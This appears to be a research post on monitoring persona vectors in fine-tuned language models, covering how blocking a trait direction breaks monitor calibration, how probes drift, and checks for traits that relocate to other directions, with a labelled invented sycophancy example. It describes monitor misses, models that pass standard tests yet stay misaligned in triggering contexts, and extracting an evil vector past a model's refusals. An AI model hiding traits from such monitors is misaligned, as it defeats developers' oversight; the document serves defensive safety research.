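False alarms are likely because harmless training also moves the readings. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one set of questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. In the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless answers moved the seven readings 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous ones did. Yet no model trained on harmless answers was misaligned more than 0.46% of the time. The monitor also gave little advance warning. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment in 16 of 24 runs that became dangerous, earlier in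 four and later in four. The monitor is most useful for deciding when to run a more demanding test of behaviour.

### Why a block breaks the calibration

In ordinary fine-tuning, the reading and the trait rise together because the training data push both. The relationship can be written as

trait = κΔ + e

where κΔ is the part that goes with the reading and e is what other representations contribute. Calibration works if e is small or grows in step with Δ. A block holds Δ near zero, so whatever trait remains is e, which the calibration runs never measured separately.

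In the toy model without a narrow route, a monitor on the main route would look almost perfect during ordinary training. After training with the main route blocked, the monitor would predict no trait, even once the second route had supplied nearly all of the trait.

Even if the developer turns off a blocking projection before measuring activations along the persona vector v, a flat reading fits both a model without the trait and a model that carries it in other representations. A raised reading is more informative, because it suggests that the block was incomplete or that the weights learned to write along v despite it.

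In experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, changes much milder than a block upset their monitor's calibration. When they applied it to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% after. It also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not make it reliable on them. A monitor for blocked training would need to be calibrated on blocked runs, including some in which the trait came back.

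Monitoring several traits may help if the block covers only one of them. In these models, directions for desirable traits had cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with directions for undesirable ones. Projecting out one of two directions with a cosine of −0.45 leaves the other with 89% of its length, so activations can still vary along most of it. But the stress tests did not include a blocked direction, and a relocated trait might not show up on the other six.

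### How much trait vectors vary without a block

A vector recomputed from the trained model may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the block, such as ordinary fine-tuning. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, then updated the models and tested the frozen probes on 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and random seed. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC. After quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, only 2% did. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss in 42 tests, so the information was still linearly readable.

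The loss depended on the property. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Results also differ between kinds of training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds that standard probes on a small Qwen model lose about 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning on refusals. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts still work on models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, even though the representation has rotated. A developer therefore cannot use a figure for normal drift that was measured on another trait or training method.

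Context changes trait vectors even when the weights stay the same. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) recomputes trait vectors after prompting a model to adopt different personas, and finds that the model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under each one. These differences correspond to differences in how steering changes behaviour and how well probes work. Fine-tuning on bad data may also change a model's persona, so a vector computed from the default assistant could fail after that training, when a developer most needs it. Some properties depend less on persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trains linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model will choose. It finds a preference vector that tracks the models' choices as they change across a range of prompts and situations.

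Over longer stretches of training, a vector can rotate far and still keep its effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows four personas through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions but could still steer the finished chat model. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

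The trait itself can also change. As OLMo-3's evil vector rotated, the evil answers used to compute it increasingly included sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure. The format of those answers can also affect how well the vector steers. The study computed evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, then used each to steer all three formats. Trait scores rose by 3.7 to 25.5 points out of 100, and the smallest rise, from using a dialogue vector on stories, was not statistically significant. A new vector should therefore come from the same prompts and format as the old one.

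Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not compute an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil answers needed. They computed one from a publicly available fine-tuned version that did write them, then added it to the original model. The original's average evil score reached 61.6 out of 100 at layer 14. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have scored either very high or very low. Some of the remaining refusals began in the model's written reasoning, which identified that the answer was becoming harmful and then changed to a refusal.

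A model may still represent a trait even when researchers cannot extract a vector for it, and a related model may supply the missing direction. But Zeng and colleagues did not compare their result with random vectors of the same length, and they do not claim that their vector is the only direction for evil.

### What a low cosine can mean

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why behaviour cannot single out one steering direction. For small steering strengths α, the model's output scores change approximately linearly:

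o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If a vector n has no effect on the outputs, so that Jn = 0, then v + n steers the model just as v does. Even so, the cosine between v and v + n is only 0.32 if n is at right angles to v and three times as long.

They also computed two vectors for each of five traits in two models, one from a difference of means and one from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on trait scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because two vectors would also have similar effects if neither changed the outputs much. That seems a real possibility for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since those vectors point in largely opposite directions.

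After a block, there is a more basic reason to expect a low cosine. Let δ′ be the new difference between mean activations on answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Its cosine with v is

cos(δ′, v) = (mean reading on trait answers − mean reading on other answers) / ‖δ′‖

The cosine's numerator is a difference between readings on the old vector. If the block makes those readings equal, the cosine is zero wherever the trait is now represented, and even if δ′ reflects something other than the trait. A low cosine is therefore largely the same finding as a flat reading on the old vector, and the two should not count as separate evidence that the trait moved.

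### A sequence of checks

The checks need the starting model, the blocked model as deployed, and a control model fine-tuned on the same data without a block.

**Behaviour on varied prompts.** The developer scores all three models on general questions, on questions that resemble the training data, and with any system prompt used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards and inoculation prompting can each leave a model that passes standard tests but is as broadly misaligned as an untreated model in a triggering context. If the control model shows the trait and the blocked model doesn't show it on any set of prompts, there is no sign that the trait moved. The remaining checks should use whichever prompts bring out the trait.

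The developer then tests the second condition for relocation by measuring activation along v on those answers and projecting v out again. If projecting it out weakens the trait, the block was too weak.

The developer computes a fresh vector v′, scaled to length 1, from the blocked model's own answers and measures its cosine with v. Computing v′ separately from two halves of the questions shows how much it varies by chance, and computing a fresh vector from the control model shows how far ordinary fine-tuning rotates the vector away from v. A low cosine between v′ and v is interesting only if the cosine between the two halves' vectors and the cosine between the control model's vector and v are both much higher.

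The answers may also have changed, as OLMo-3's evil answers did. To tell a change in the answers from a change in the model, the developer can run the blocked model's answers through the starting model and compute a vector there. If that vector is close to v, the starting model represents the same answers along the old direction, so the model has changed. If it is far from v, the blocked model may be showing a version of the trait that v never captured.

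A linear probe and a small neural network, both trained on the blocked model's activations, can test whether the trait can still be detected there. If the linear probe succeeds, the information lies along some direction. If only the network succeeds, the information may be nonlinear, but concluding this requires larger samples. If both fail, the trait may be at another layer or token, or every answer may show it, leaving no answers without the trait for comparison.

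Control labels show how much of a probe's success comes from its own flexibility. The developer gives every question a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict that label from new answers to those questions. If this probe predicts the labels as well as the original probe detects the trait, the original may just be recognising questions. A second control trains the probe on the starting model's activations for the same answers. Any capable model may recognise sycophancy in a text it reads, so success there would mean the probe had found nothing specific to the blocked model. Reading the activation just before the answer begins reduces this problem, because the probe then has to predict what the model will do.

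So far, there is little sign that training against probes forces a trait into a purely nonlinear form. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness even after runs against an updated nonlinear detector made of 16 probes. Their AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.87, only slightly lower than before training.

**Patching.** Replacing the blocked model's whole activation with the starting model's, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments, can show which layer carries the trait. To test a particular direction, the developer should restore only that part of the activation. Let u be the part of v′ at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. For the same text, the patch is

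h′ = h + u(uᵀh(start) − uᵀh)

If patching the activation along u removes the trait, the blocked model depended on u to produce it. If only replacing the whole activation removes the trait, the model depended on some other direction or a nonlinear combination. Patching a random direction in the same way and checking that the answers stay coherent help distinguish an effect on the trait from general damage to the model.

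**Steering.** Adding v to the blocked model tests whether the later layers still respond to the old direction as they did before. To test for a route that existed before training, the developer should add u rather than v′ to the starting model, because even a small component of v′ along v might account for the effect.

### An invented diagnosis

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service transcripts in which staff often agree with customers who are wrong. It projects out the sycophancy vector v during training and switches the projection off at deployment. It then scores 500 answers from each model.

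| Model | Sycophantic answers | Change in average reading on v |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 8% | – |
| Control, no block | 62% | +2.7 |
| Blocked | 41% | −0.05 |

In the control run, each unit of the persona vector reading corresponds to 20 percentage points of sycophancy. A monitor calibrated on that run would predict about 7% sycophancy for the blocked model, but the actual figure is 41%.

The company computes a fresh vector from the blocked model's answers. The difference between the mean activations for sycophantic and frank answers has length 6 and a component of 0.6 along v, so its cosine with v is 0.10. Vectors from two halves of the questions have a cosine of 0.93 with each other, so chance doesn't explain the low value. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain it either, since the control model's fresh vector has a cosine of 0.85 with v. A new linear probe, trained on activations from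 just before each answer, predicts sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.52 on the control labels.

At this point, the trait is present, the old reading is flat and another direction predicts the trait. Several explanations remain possible.

| Explanation | Check | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block was too weak | Project v out of the blocked model | 41% → 40% | Unlikely |
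| The trait appears only on some prompts | Compare general and customer-service prompts | 38% and 44%, with flat readings on both | Ruled out for these prompts |
| v has changed its meaning | Add v to the blocked model | 41% → 72% | Unlikely |
| The answers show a different kind of sycophancy | Compute a vector for the same answers in the starting model | Cosine of 0.78 with v | Unlikely |
| u predicts the trait but does not cause it | Restore the starting model's values along u | 41% → 12% | Ruled out as the main explanation |
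| The model already had a second route | Add u to the starting model | 8% → 33% | Supported in part |

Restoring a random direction leaves the rate at 41%, so the patch's effect is specific to u. The blocked model meets all three conditions for relocation because it is sycophantic, v does not carry the trait, and u does. The rate after patching u is 12%, about two standard errors above the starting rate of 8%, so a small part of the trait may lie elsewhere.

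The last row shows that the starting model's later layers could already turn a signal along u into sycophantic answers, so training did not create all of the new route. To find out whether ordinary prompts also produced that signal, the company measures u in the starting model. The reading is the same whether the customer is right or wrong, whereas in the blocked model it is 3 units higher when the customer is wrong. Training therefore appears to have connected customers' mistakes to an output route that already existed. If the reading had also differed in the starting model, the whole route would probably have been there before training. Training would have had to build the later part as well if adding u to the starting model had done nothing.

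If the patch along u had left the rate at 41%, the same low cosine and successful probe would have been misleading. The company would then have to patch whole activations one layer at a time to find where the trait depends on the changed model, and search for a direction again there. If whole-activation patches removed the trait but no patch along a single direction did, the trait might be encoded in a subspace of several directions or in a nonlinear way. Patching progressively larger subspaces could help distinguish these possibilities, but failing to find a small subspace would not prove that the encoding was nonlinear.
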